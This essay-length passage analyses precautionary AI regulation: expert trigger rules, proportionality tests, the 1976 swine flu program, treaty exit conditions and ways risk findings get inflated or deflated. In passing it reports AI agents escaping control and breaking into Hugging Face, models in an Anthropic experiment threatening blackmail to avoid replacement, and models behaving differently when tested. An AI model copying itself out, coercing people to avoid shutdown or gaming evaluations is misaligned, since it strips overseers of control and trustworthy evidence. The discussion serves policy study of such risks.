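Suppose ten of twelve experts, several of them skeptics, found that a new model might be able to escape its developer's control and that nobody could responsibly dismiss the danger. This finding would give the EU's scientific panel nearly everything it needed to issue an alert, provided the experts described how the escape could happen. It could also be decisive under a licensing law, because it would give the regulator a respectable reason to withhold approval until the developer answered the experts. It would have no direct legal effect in California. It would carry little weight with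 a judge applying Anthropic's draft, and the developer might even quote the skeptics' low probabilities to argue that the danger was not imminent.

The FRONTIER Act falls somewhere between, as the Astra case shows. OpenAI's first finding, that it could not rule out a Critical ability, might have been enough for a provisional order so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Tests confirmed the ability well within the 45 days, which would have given the Secretary facts for a written finding. Even then, OpenAI could have argued that an ability is not an impending disaster, particularly since OpenAI still controlled the model. The EU's powers would also have been awkward to use, because they apply mainly to models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and Astra was unreleased.

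Legislators can write a statute that gives legal weight to the experts' agreement. In the EU, crossing a computing threshold already creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut. A law could give the panel's finding the same effect for light measures. If ten of the twelve members agreed, the developer would have to let outside evaluators test the model within 30 days or show why the panel is wrong. Regulators would still need evidence from those tests to restrict the model. In the United States, the cottonseed case would support a duty to allow testing. The experts' shared concern in that case supported a duty to collect evidence, even though the evidence of harm was too thin for a limit on the dust.

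## Choosing the measure and ending it

Legislators can give legal weight to a finding that a danger is a live possibility, but the finding does not determine which measure they should attach to it. Twelve experts who all refuse to dismiss the escape of an AI agent may favor anything from a reporting form to a halt in training. The break-even formula can compare these measures once someone has assigned a value to every gain and loss. People disagree about these values, such as how bad it is to delay a medicine or restrict research.

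### Four tests of a proportionate response

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, offers a way to settle such disputes without converting everything into money. He calls a response to a risk proportionate if it passes four tests:

1. **Permissibility in principle.** The response must fit society's shared values well enough that it could be right in some circumstances. It may not violate rights that international law treats as absolute, such as freedom from torture. Governments may restrict many other rights for a good enough reason, so few proposals fail at this stage.
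2. **Adequacy.** The response must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If nothing can do that, it must achieve the largest reduction that any permissible option offers.
3. **Reasonable necessity.** The response may not impose harms or costs beyond those that adequacy requires. In 2018, for example, the EU banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies, not all synthetic pesticides.
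4. **Consistency.** The response must fit with how society treats comparable risks, or its supporters must be able to justify the difference. It also may not create a new danger so serious that people would want to undo the response.

The UK government failed the consistency test in the summer of 2020, when it encouraged people to go back to restaurants while preparing for a second wave of COVID-19.

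### Citizens as judges

Experts can estimate how far a measure would reduce a risk, but how much risk is acceptable depends on people's values. In March 2020, scientific advisers told the UK government to close schools as soon as practical. In doing so, they judged that the harm to children mattered less than a shortage of intensive care beds. Birch objects that a small group of advisers used their own values to make this trade-off for the whole country, which he calls the "tyranny of expert values", though he does not say they were wrong.

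He would give such decisions to a panel of at least 150 citizens, chosen at random to resemble the population. They would meet for about six days and discuss each test in groups of 10 to 25. Experts would explain the likely effects of each option without saying which they preferred. Elected politicians could then accept, change or reject the panel's advice.

Whoever writes the list of options can still steer the result. In Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' panel, 99 percent of members voted in favor of forests and better forest management. But nobody asked them to choose between specific policies, though the main parties' promises ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. Birch would therefore publish the list in advance and let affected groups add feasible options.

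The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel have not heard its evidence or arguments, so they have no good reason to defer to it. Birch replies that panels should handle only questions where society agrees on the aim but disagrees on the means. A halt to AI development could fall outside that limit. If a panel recommended a halt to a government that had won an election on a promise to invest in AI, Birch would want a referendum.

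Convening a citizens' panel after a worrying test result would take too long. The panel could instead meet while legislators are still drafting the trigger rule, so that only the experts would still have to make their finding when the evidence arrives. But a national panel cannot represent people in other countries, who would share the danger and the losses from a halt.

### Four measures for one danger

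Suppose a panel considers the possibility that an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers and keep running. The table shows how four measures might fare, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Measure | Permissible in principle? | Adequate? | Reasonably necessary? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, if officials protect trade secrets | Not alone, since a report stops nothing | Yes, because it costs little | Yes; airlines already report accidents |
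| Outside evaluation | Yes, with the same protection | Only if a bad result leads to a restriction | For the most capable models | Mostly, though evaluators' access gives thieves another target |
| Restricted release | Yes | Only for agents that escape from customers | If it covers long unsupervised tasks and leaves other uses alone | Doubtful if rivals sell the same ability freely |
| Halt to training | Probably, for a limited time | Prevents more capable models but leaves existing ones running | Only if the milder measures together are not enough | Doubtful if less careful developers carry on |

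A reporting duty may be clearly worthwhile under the break-even formula and still fail the adequacy test because it leaves most of the risk in place. The panel would then have to combine it with other measures, using the table as a guide. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and tests in the summer of 2026, so a limit on sales would not have stopped them. Outside evaluation combined with limits on what agents may do inside the company would address that danger better.

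The adequacy test also has a flaw. If the panel decides that no measure can make the risk acceptable, it must choose the option that reduces the risk most, which will often be a halt. The necessity test doesn't solve this, because it rules out only harms that aren't needed to achieve the required reduction. A cautious panel could therefore have to order a halt for every catastrophe that experts refuse to dismiss, even if a halt is only slightly safer than the next-best option. Only the consistency test is likely to prevent this. It would be better to let the panel consider directly whether the last bit of safety is worth what must be given up for it.

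### Running ahead of the technology

Under Birch's run-ahead principle, regulation should go further than would be proportionate to the risks of current technology alone, because it should also take into account the risks of "credible future trajectories". He proposed the principle for AI systems that might be able to suffer, because a sudden breakthrough could create such a system before society had discussed what to do.

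The argument applies at least as well to dangerous capabilities, because a law written for today's AI agents may be out of date before it takes effect.

The principle does not settle how far ahead regulation should run. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Birch thinks the idea deserves discussion but doubts that anyone could draw the ban's boundaries sensibly. A ban based on current theories of consciousness would cover some very simple programs and miss the large language models that people argue about. Adding those models would extend the ban to almost the whole industry. He prefers licenses tied to an enforceable code of practice, because covering too many companies does less harm when the obligations are light.

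People can also justify almost any restriction by imagining a "credible trajectory." One way to limit this is to prepare measures early but wait for more evidence before using them. The US government did not separate these two steps in its 1976 response to swine flu.

### The 1976 swine flu program

In early 1976 an Army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu. Scientists believed a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Nobody under 50 was likely to have specific antibodies against the swine flu virus. Investigators found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no similar outbreak elsewhere. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, a 1978 study for the US health secretary, reconstructed what the government did next.

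On March 10 the government's vaccine advisers met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not compare their figures. They also did not separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. If a repeat of 1918 would kill a million Americans, a 2 percent chance of one means 20,000 expected deaths. But if 2 percent is the chance of any pandemic, and a pandemic has only a 2 percent chance of being that deadly, the expected deaths from a repeat of 1918 are 400.

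The advisers' uncertainty disappeared as the warning moved up through the government. CDC director David Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later, health secretary David Mathews told the budget director that there "will be a major flu epidemic" and projected a million deaths.

Sencer also presented making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single "go or no go" decision. The government had about two weeks to decide whether to make the vaccine, because manufacturers needed to secure supplies of the eggs they grow it in, but the decision to vaccinate people didn't have that deadline. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

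There were reasons not to wait. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and air travelers could carry the flu across the country faster than that. A senior official also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. But some skeptical state officials later claimed they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of a second outbreak.

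President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate everyone, and Congress provided $135 million. Trials then showed that a single dose worked poorly in children. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers, so Congress changed the law to make the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit. Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later three elderly people died shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination, although investigators found no connection to the vaccine.

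The government suspended the program on December 16 after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. By then, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Mass vaccination never resumed. The pandemic did not come, and that fall doctors found only one human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

The government may have been right to prepare even though no pandemic came, since most precautions against unlikely dangers turn out to be unnecessary. The more serious mistake was to commit to vaccination before it was necessary. Stockpiling the vaccine instead would have saved little money, since the vaccine itself accounted for $100 million of the $134 million Sencer had estimated. But it would have spared 40 million people the medical risk of a vaccine they turned out not to need, and the CDC much of the damage to its reputation.

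In *Reflections*, the book's final chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also want officials to publish the assumptions behind each decision and to state in advance what evidence would change their plans. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended fixed points for re-evaluation. Sencer replied that officials had already reconsidered the program in June, July and December. But by July nobody had found a new case anywhere for months, and this did not change the program, because Ford had never said what a lack of cases would mean.

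The program was also harder to end than it should have been. In January 1977 a different flu strain, A/Victoria, broke out in a Miami nursing home. The government had combined its stock of A/Victoria vaccine with the swine flu vaccine, so the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, could not release one without the other. He resumed vaccination for people at high risk. If an AI law combined safety reporting and a development halt in one order, officials could likewise be unable to end the halt without losing the reports.

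### Asking for brakes without braking

Fifty years later, employees of AI companies asked for the kind of preparations Alexander had wanted. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 of them published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They feared that AI systems would speed up AI research until people could no longer understand or control the results. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324.

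The signatories had not yet asked anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, supported by a third party, rather than a pause itself (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the reason: a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The companies would therefore need a way to check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

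The signatories disagree about much else, as their comments in the blogger Zvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* show. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that people must coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan, a reason close to the definition of a live possibility. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, accepts that the world may never need to use the tools. Another OpenAI signatory opposes stopping AI development altogether. All of them can sign because an option can be worth having even if they doubt it will ever be needed, just as people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire.

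The signatories do not represent everyone in the industry. In a rough count that Zvi reproduces, about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening, ranging from 9.8 percent at Anthropic to 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the statement or not seen it.

The economist Christian Catalini responded to the statement by asking why China would wait if American companies slowed down. That is a strong objection to slowing down alone, but the signatories had asked for international tools, and nobody will know whether China would accept them until someone proposes a workable system. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the companies could just stop. OpenAI's pause over Astra showed that they can, but it lasted weeks and did not bind any competitor. Others suspected the leading companies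 of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Readers can't rule that out from the statement because it does not describe the tools or specify who would control them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the statement was too mild. He pointed out that "address emerging risks" could refer to the latest break-in by an AI agent or the replacement of humanity. Zvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and helped attract signatures.

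The signatories also never agreed on what finding would justify using the tools, which was the hardest question. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 percent agreed that leading developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but each expert was similarly free to decide what was sufficient.

Within six weeks of the statement, some people thought the time had come. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers urged the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. Other signatories could reply that they had asked only for preparations, and neither side could use the statement to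 show that the other was wrong.

### Who decides that the danger has passed

Exit conditions are hard to write, and earlier treaties offer little help. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of these treaties specifies what would have to happen for it to achieve its purpose and end. Most of their provisions on ending cover countries that want to leave early.

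His example is a treaty in which the NATO countries and China limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The parties could raise the limit in steps as they met agreed conditions. Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, in this order of importance:

- accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real danger;
- how much control it leaves to each country;
- whether everyone can verify it;
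- whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on the danger. A year without serious incidents is also fairly easy to check, but if a strict limit was in force, it is weak evidence about what would happen without one. Progress in safety research and in society's defenses is the most accurate sign that it is safe to continue, but someone has to judge how much progress there has been.

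If the parties appointed a council of experts, they would have to decide what to ask it. They could ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. Governments might not accept the answer, because they may be more or less cautious than the experts or may care more about other harms, such as mass unemployment. Narrower questions are easier to answer but can give false reassurance. Finke describes one safety test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too soon.

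Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The governments would have to accept them. In extraordinary circumstances a country could withdraw with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. The notice should give the remaining members time to respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up.

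His plan lets governments act before they know enough to write a good exit condition. Skeptics may reasonably refuse to accept a limit without knowing what would lift it, but the five-year deadline makes the plan tolerable for them.

### When the experts never agree

If the governments in Finke's example cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the treaty for two more years or end it. He does not say what happens if they still disagree after that. Any exit condition that depends on agreement needs a default in case the parties don't reach it, because the trigger rule was designed for experts who disagree.

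Suppose twelve judges need ten votes to overrule the default. Any three of them can then end a measure that expires by default, or keep in place one that continues by default. If the judges split seven to five in either direction, the measure ends under the first default and continues under the second.

Expiry by default prevents a precaution from outliving its purpose. It also makes agreement easier at the start, since skeptics know the measure can't last without further votes. But the danger may be unchanged when the measure expires. Finke warns that companies expecting a limit to lapse can use the wait to prepare to race ahead, and that lobbyists can concentrate on the renewal vote. Political relations may also be at their worst when the date arrives. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear weapons, by five years. Russia then suspended its participation,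 and the treaty has since expired, although the weapons remain dangerous.

Letting a restriction continue by default avoids a sudden loss of protection, but it gives people who benefit from the restriction little reason to look for evidence against it. Calling a treaty permanent doesn't guarantee that it will last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, yet the United States used its withdrawal clause to leave in 2002.

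Whether a measure should continue or expire by default depends on how much of a burden it is while the experts disagree. A duty to report incidents could continue until ten of the twelve judges find it useless, since it imposes little burden and produces evidence that may settle the dispute. A halt to training should expire after a few months unless ten judges vote to renew it. To avoid a race among developers when the halt lapses, the law could then require outside evaluation and limit releases until the judges vote on those measures too.

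The judges should also vote separately on the danger and the measure, because a measure can fail while the danger remains. In December 1976 the US government stopped vaccinating people against swine flu because the vaccine might be harming them, and it could do so without first deciding whether the disease would return.

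## How claims of plausibility can be gamed

Once a finding that a risk is possible can trigger a measure, anyone who would gain or lose from the measure has a reason to influence the finding. They can make the danger look more or less plausible than the evidence warrants. Honest people also do both by accident, so it is usually easier to show that a claim is misleading than to show that someone meant it to mislead.

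### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney learned that a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden a month before the September 11 attacks. Nobody could tell whether the man had offered al-Qaeda help with a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance of such help, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, retells the episode in the London Review of Books, drawing on a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind.

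According to Judis's *Panic Attack* (2006), Cheney later applied the same reasoning to Iraq. He argued that Saddam Hussein might develop a nuclear weapon and pass it to terrorists, and that even a 1 percent chance of that was too much. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no weapons of mass destruction. Waldron puts the Iraqi deaths that followed in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

The main mistake was treating 1 percent as 100 percent when choosing the response, rather than setting the bar at 1 percent. As ABC News' *Who's Counting* notes, even a smaller probability can sometimes justify some kind of action. Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion and a measure is sure to prevent it. If the probability of an attack is 1 percent, the measure is worth up to $10 billion. If officials treat the attack as certain, they will pay up to $1 trillion, a hundred times that amount. They will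 also tend to overlook the harm their response may cause, which is Cass Sunstein's objection to the doctrine.

Waldron thinks many people who sincerely suspected Iraq of having weapons would have put the chance far above 1 percent, perhaps at one in five or one in three. At those odds, the danger was plausible by any reasonable standard. But that could have justified inspections, which the UN had resumed in November 2002, without justifying a war.

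The doctrine also let officials pick the threats they already wanted to act on, because nearly any threat met its bar. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1 percent threat as a certainty. A dictator who wants to survive has little reason to give terrorists a bomb that investigators might trace to him, so supporters of the war made the threat seem plausible by calling Saddam a madman. Judis cites documents found after the invasion that show Saddam was mostly worried about Shiites, Kurds and his own Republican Guard. Judis would base foreign policy on what is likely "or at least genuinely possible", rather than on whatever is conceivable.

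Waldron also believes that some officials lied about how sure they were and wanted the war for other reasons. No bar can stop people from lying, but a trigger rule would at least have required the officials to persuade judges they had not chosen, some of them skeptics, and would have set in advance which response a mere possibility allowed.

### Making a danger look more plausible

Contrived demonstrations are the easiest kind of inflation to document, because researchers usually describe the contrivance themselves. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, AI models handling email at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Several models threatened in most runs to expose him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and reported that they knew of no such case in real use.

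Researchers can fairly defend extreme tests by pointing out that engineers also crash cars on purpose. An extreme test can reveal a failure before anyone gets hurt, and it shows that the models are capable of the behavior. The result becomes misleading when someone quotes the blackmail rate from such a test as if it measured how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. A panel can guard against this by asking how many set-ups the researchers tried and what happened in the ones they did not publish.

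*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* accuses *AI 2027*, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, of relying on stories that persuade by being coherent. A story can always be given a different ending. Its detail can also mislead, because each added step makes the story more vivid but less likely. If each of a scenario's ten steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance of happening.

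*AI 2027* came with predictive models, but the post's author thinks they contain hidden and probably biased assumptions. The author compares them to the budgets that local politicians adjust until a railway looks profitable, though without alleging bad faith. One commenter replied that the post supports this criticism by linking to two critical blog posts, without naming a particular flaw, which makes it something of a narrative argument too. A scenario is still useful for showing how a harm could happen, which people need to know before they can design a precaution, but it should not count as evidence that the harm will happen.

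Selective citation is harder to identify. The same post criticizes forecasters for using METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which come mainly from software work, as evidence of progress in every field. Another commenter compares this to medical research on animals, which doctors still learn from even though it does not replicate human disease. Both are right, and a panel can handle the problem by asking anyone who cites a study to state what it measured. Hansson's test of alternative effects also helps, because it requires people to look for the evidence they left out.

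Companies may also gain from alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of the risk of misuse, and critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. The caution could have been sincere even if the alarm was false, and OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment in caution. There is less reason to suspect a publicity stunt with Astra in 2026, because OpenAI's warning delayed the company's own training and the UK government's tests later supported the rating. But companies can have several motives at once. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who considered OpenAI's effort legitimate, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause.

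Critics also accuse leading companies of seeking rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This accusation does not fit the laws in California, New York and Illinois well, because their main duties fall on large developers. It could fit a licensing system better, since a company with hundreds of safety staff can prepare a safety case more easily than a startup can. Legislators can address this problem without establishing a company's motive by asking what a rule would cost a small developer and whether a cheaper one would protect people equally well.

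### Making a danger look less plausible

Tobacco companies set the pattern for deflation. An executive at one of them wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". The companies could delay regulation by keeping the harms of smoking in doubt, without having to prove that smoking was safe. Casper and colleagues cite historians who found the same "deny and delay" tactics in the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

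Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess who said them, to show how familiar the arguments about AI sound. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from the letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote against SB 1047. The resemblance is striking, but people also ask for evidence when there really is little of it. The US Surgeon General had already reported by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, while nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence of mass-casualty harm from AI.

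Casper and colleagues document that a 2024 article by Bommasani and others failed to disclose the company ties of five of its authors, who included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the article gained a note stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal. The note did not name those authors or the companies. This is a conflict of interest, but unlike the tobacco memo, it does not show that anyone argued for more evidence in order to delay.

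A better sign of sincerity is whether skeptics will say what evidence would change their minds, and whether they support looking for it. Casper and colleagues found the article weak on the first point. It called for milestones such as a taxonomy of risks but didn't define what would count as reaching them, so opponents could always say they hadn't been met. Casper and colleagues noted that existing work had arguably already met the taxonomy milestone. The article did better on the second point because it also called for testing and incident reporting, though it didn't assign regulators a role.

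People can also make a danger seem smaller by redefining the hypothesis or changing the threshold. Anthropic replaced its AI R&D-4 threshold soon after finding it hard to rule out, which looks like a case of this, although nobody has shown that this was the reason. A clearer dispute concerns Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models' risks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

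The difference matters because doubling the earlier rate of AI progress is one way to cross Anthropic's current research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. In Anthropic's defense, its best estimate was less than a doubling, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The public wording was accurate, but it left readers more confident than Anthropic was.

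Weak tests can make a danger seem implausible even when no one hides a result. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic shared non-public material for the review, and METR expected it to revise the report in response, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to hide a problem.

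Tests can also be run too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Other tests check only for obvious problems. Casper and colleagues note that developers can easily train a model not to insult ethnic groups, while subtler biases remain in the concepts it associates with them. A test for insults would miss those biases.

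### Strategic answers on a panel

The five experts answered honestly when they put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 30 percent. The table shows what happens to their joint estimate if one of them exaggerates or the organizers pack the panel with two more members. The bar is still 1 percent.

| Method | Honest answers | Highest becomes 100% | Lowest becomes 0% | Two join at 30% | Two join at 0.1% |
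|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| Minimum | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The economist Hervé Moulin explained in 1980 why neither exaggeration moves the median. If each expert wants the panel's figure to be as close as possible to their own estimate, nobody gains by misreporting. The expert at 30 percent is already above the median, so a higher answer changes nothing, and an answer low enough to matter would push the median further from 30. The same is true in reverse for the two experts below the median. The expert in the middle already gets the figure they want.

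That argument assumes that experts care about the figure and not about the measure it triggers. Suppose the expert at 10 percent owns shares in a company that the measure would hurt, and answers 0.1 percent instead. The median falls from 2 to 0.5 percent and the measure does not go ahead. Using the median also doesn't prevent someone from packing the panel. Adding two members at 30 percent raises the median from 2 to 10 percent, and adding two at 0.1 percent takes it below the bar, even if all of them answer honestly.

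Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to encourage honesty. Under one common rule, an expert's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who believes the chance is 2 percent expects a penalty of 0.0196 for forecasting 2 percent, 0.026 for 10 percent and 0.98 for 100 percent. The honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty, though the expected penalty for forecasting zero is only 0.0004 higher.

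The rule stops working for an event like human extinction, because experts can be scored only if it doesn't happen. In that case, a forecast of 2 percent receives a penalty of 0.0004 and a forecast of zero receives none. The rule therefore rewards experts for understating the risk, and even one who believes the chance is 50 percent would score best by forecasting zero. For a catastrophe that people survive, the score may still not be available until decades after the decision.

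A finding that a danger is a real possibility cannot be scored for accuracy. The finding may have been correct even if the catastrophe never comes, just as a fire inspector can be right that a house is unsafe even if it never burns. Organizers can score panel members on related questions that resolve sooner, but a member who wants influence could answer those honestly and exaggerate only on the question that matters.

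### Tests that the subject can learn

Birch describes a related difficulty with AI systems that may be sentient, which he calls the gaming problem. When an injured animal protects a wound, that is some evidence of pain, because the animal has not learned which behaviors scientists treat as signs of pain. A language model is trained on human writing, which describes how people behave when they suffer and may include the scientists' own criteria. It can reproduce those behaviors because they match its training or please users, whether or not it feels anything, and it need not intend to deceive. Birch concludes that researchers should look for deeper signs in how a system works rather than rely on what it says and does.

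The same thing can happen to any evaluation that developers or models can learn to pass. If a company trains a model on tasks like those in a well-known ability test, the model's score rises more than its ability does, so it looks more dangerous than it is. If the company adjusts a model until it passes a well-known safety test, the model may look safer than it is. A safety test can also measure the wrong thing even when no one has trained a model to pass it. Casper and colleagues cite research by Ren and others, who found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected general ability. On such tests, a more capable model could score as safer without being safer.

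Keeping the test questions secret makes gaming harder, but a trigger rule also needs a threshold that everyone can see in advance. Drafters can meet both needs by publishing the pass mark and what a model must be shown to do, while evaluators keep the individual tasks secret and replace them regularly. This works better for testing abilities than behavior, because a model may still recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

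### Where each procedure is weakest

IPCC-style panels, elicitations and Delphis differ in who can bend the result most easily.

| Procedure | Who has the most influence | How they could inflate a danger | How they could deflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC-style assessment | Governments, and whoever picks the authors | Choose alarmed authors; leave out the skeptics' case | Keep the danger out of the outline; cut it from the summary |
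| Structured elicitation | The analyst | Invite worried experts; report the mean | Ask only about extinction; let the lowest estimate decide |
| Delphi | The organizers | Let worried volunteers join; stress alarming comments in the feedback | Stress reassuring comments; stop once worried members have dropped out |

If an assessment panel publishes its drafts and comments, outsiders can see which government asked to delete a sentence. A government is less likely to be caught if it shapes the outline instead, because few readers notice when a report leaves out a question. An expert elicitation is the easiest to check afterward. If the analyst publishes each expert's estimates, a critic can combine them with another method in a few minutes, but can't add estimates from experts who were never invited.

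A Delphi panel is the hardest to check from outside because its members are anonymous. Anonymity protects them from pressure, but it also hides who works for an AI company and who works for a group that campaigns against AI. The organizers can partly solve this by publishing how members with each kind of interest voted, as long as each group is large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

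Whoever chooses the experts could manipulate all three. Drawing members by lot from a large pool of qualified people would make it harder to pack the group, and reserving places for declared skeptics would keep them from being outnumbered by chance. Someone must still define "qualified", and the two camps would argue over whether that includes philosophers, forecasters or company engineers.

### Defenses anyone can use

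Fixing the bar in advance has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit from the treatment, compared with two of the 25 published afterward, when researchers had to register their main outcome before they began. Other changes over the period may explain part of the drop. Medical trials also have an outside registry that makes late changes visible, whereas an AI company can rewrite its own policy at any time, although Anthropic does publish a changelog.

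Disclosure of interests is necessary, but it protects against bias less than it seems to. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A panel should therefore let people with a large financial stake testify but not vote. The same rule should apply to people whose salaries depend on concern about AI.

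Publishing dissents makes it harder for a chair to present a divided panel as united, and it takes almost no effort. But a lone member can also write a dissent mainly for lawyers to quote. Readers can judge a dissent better if the majority publishes a reply.

Adversarial collaboration should expose selective citation, because an opponent will usually know which studies are missing. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, no proposed measure depended on the participants' answers, so the project does not show whether the method would keep people honest when one does.

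### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these defenses helps if only the company can see the decisive evidence. Until recently, outside evaluators worked largely on the companies' terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on that risk report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic did not do so or remove anything, but readers had to take the reviewers' word for that.

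In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic began providing it in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the material behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can publish without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

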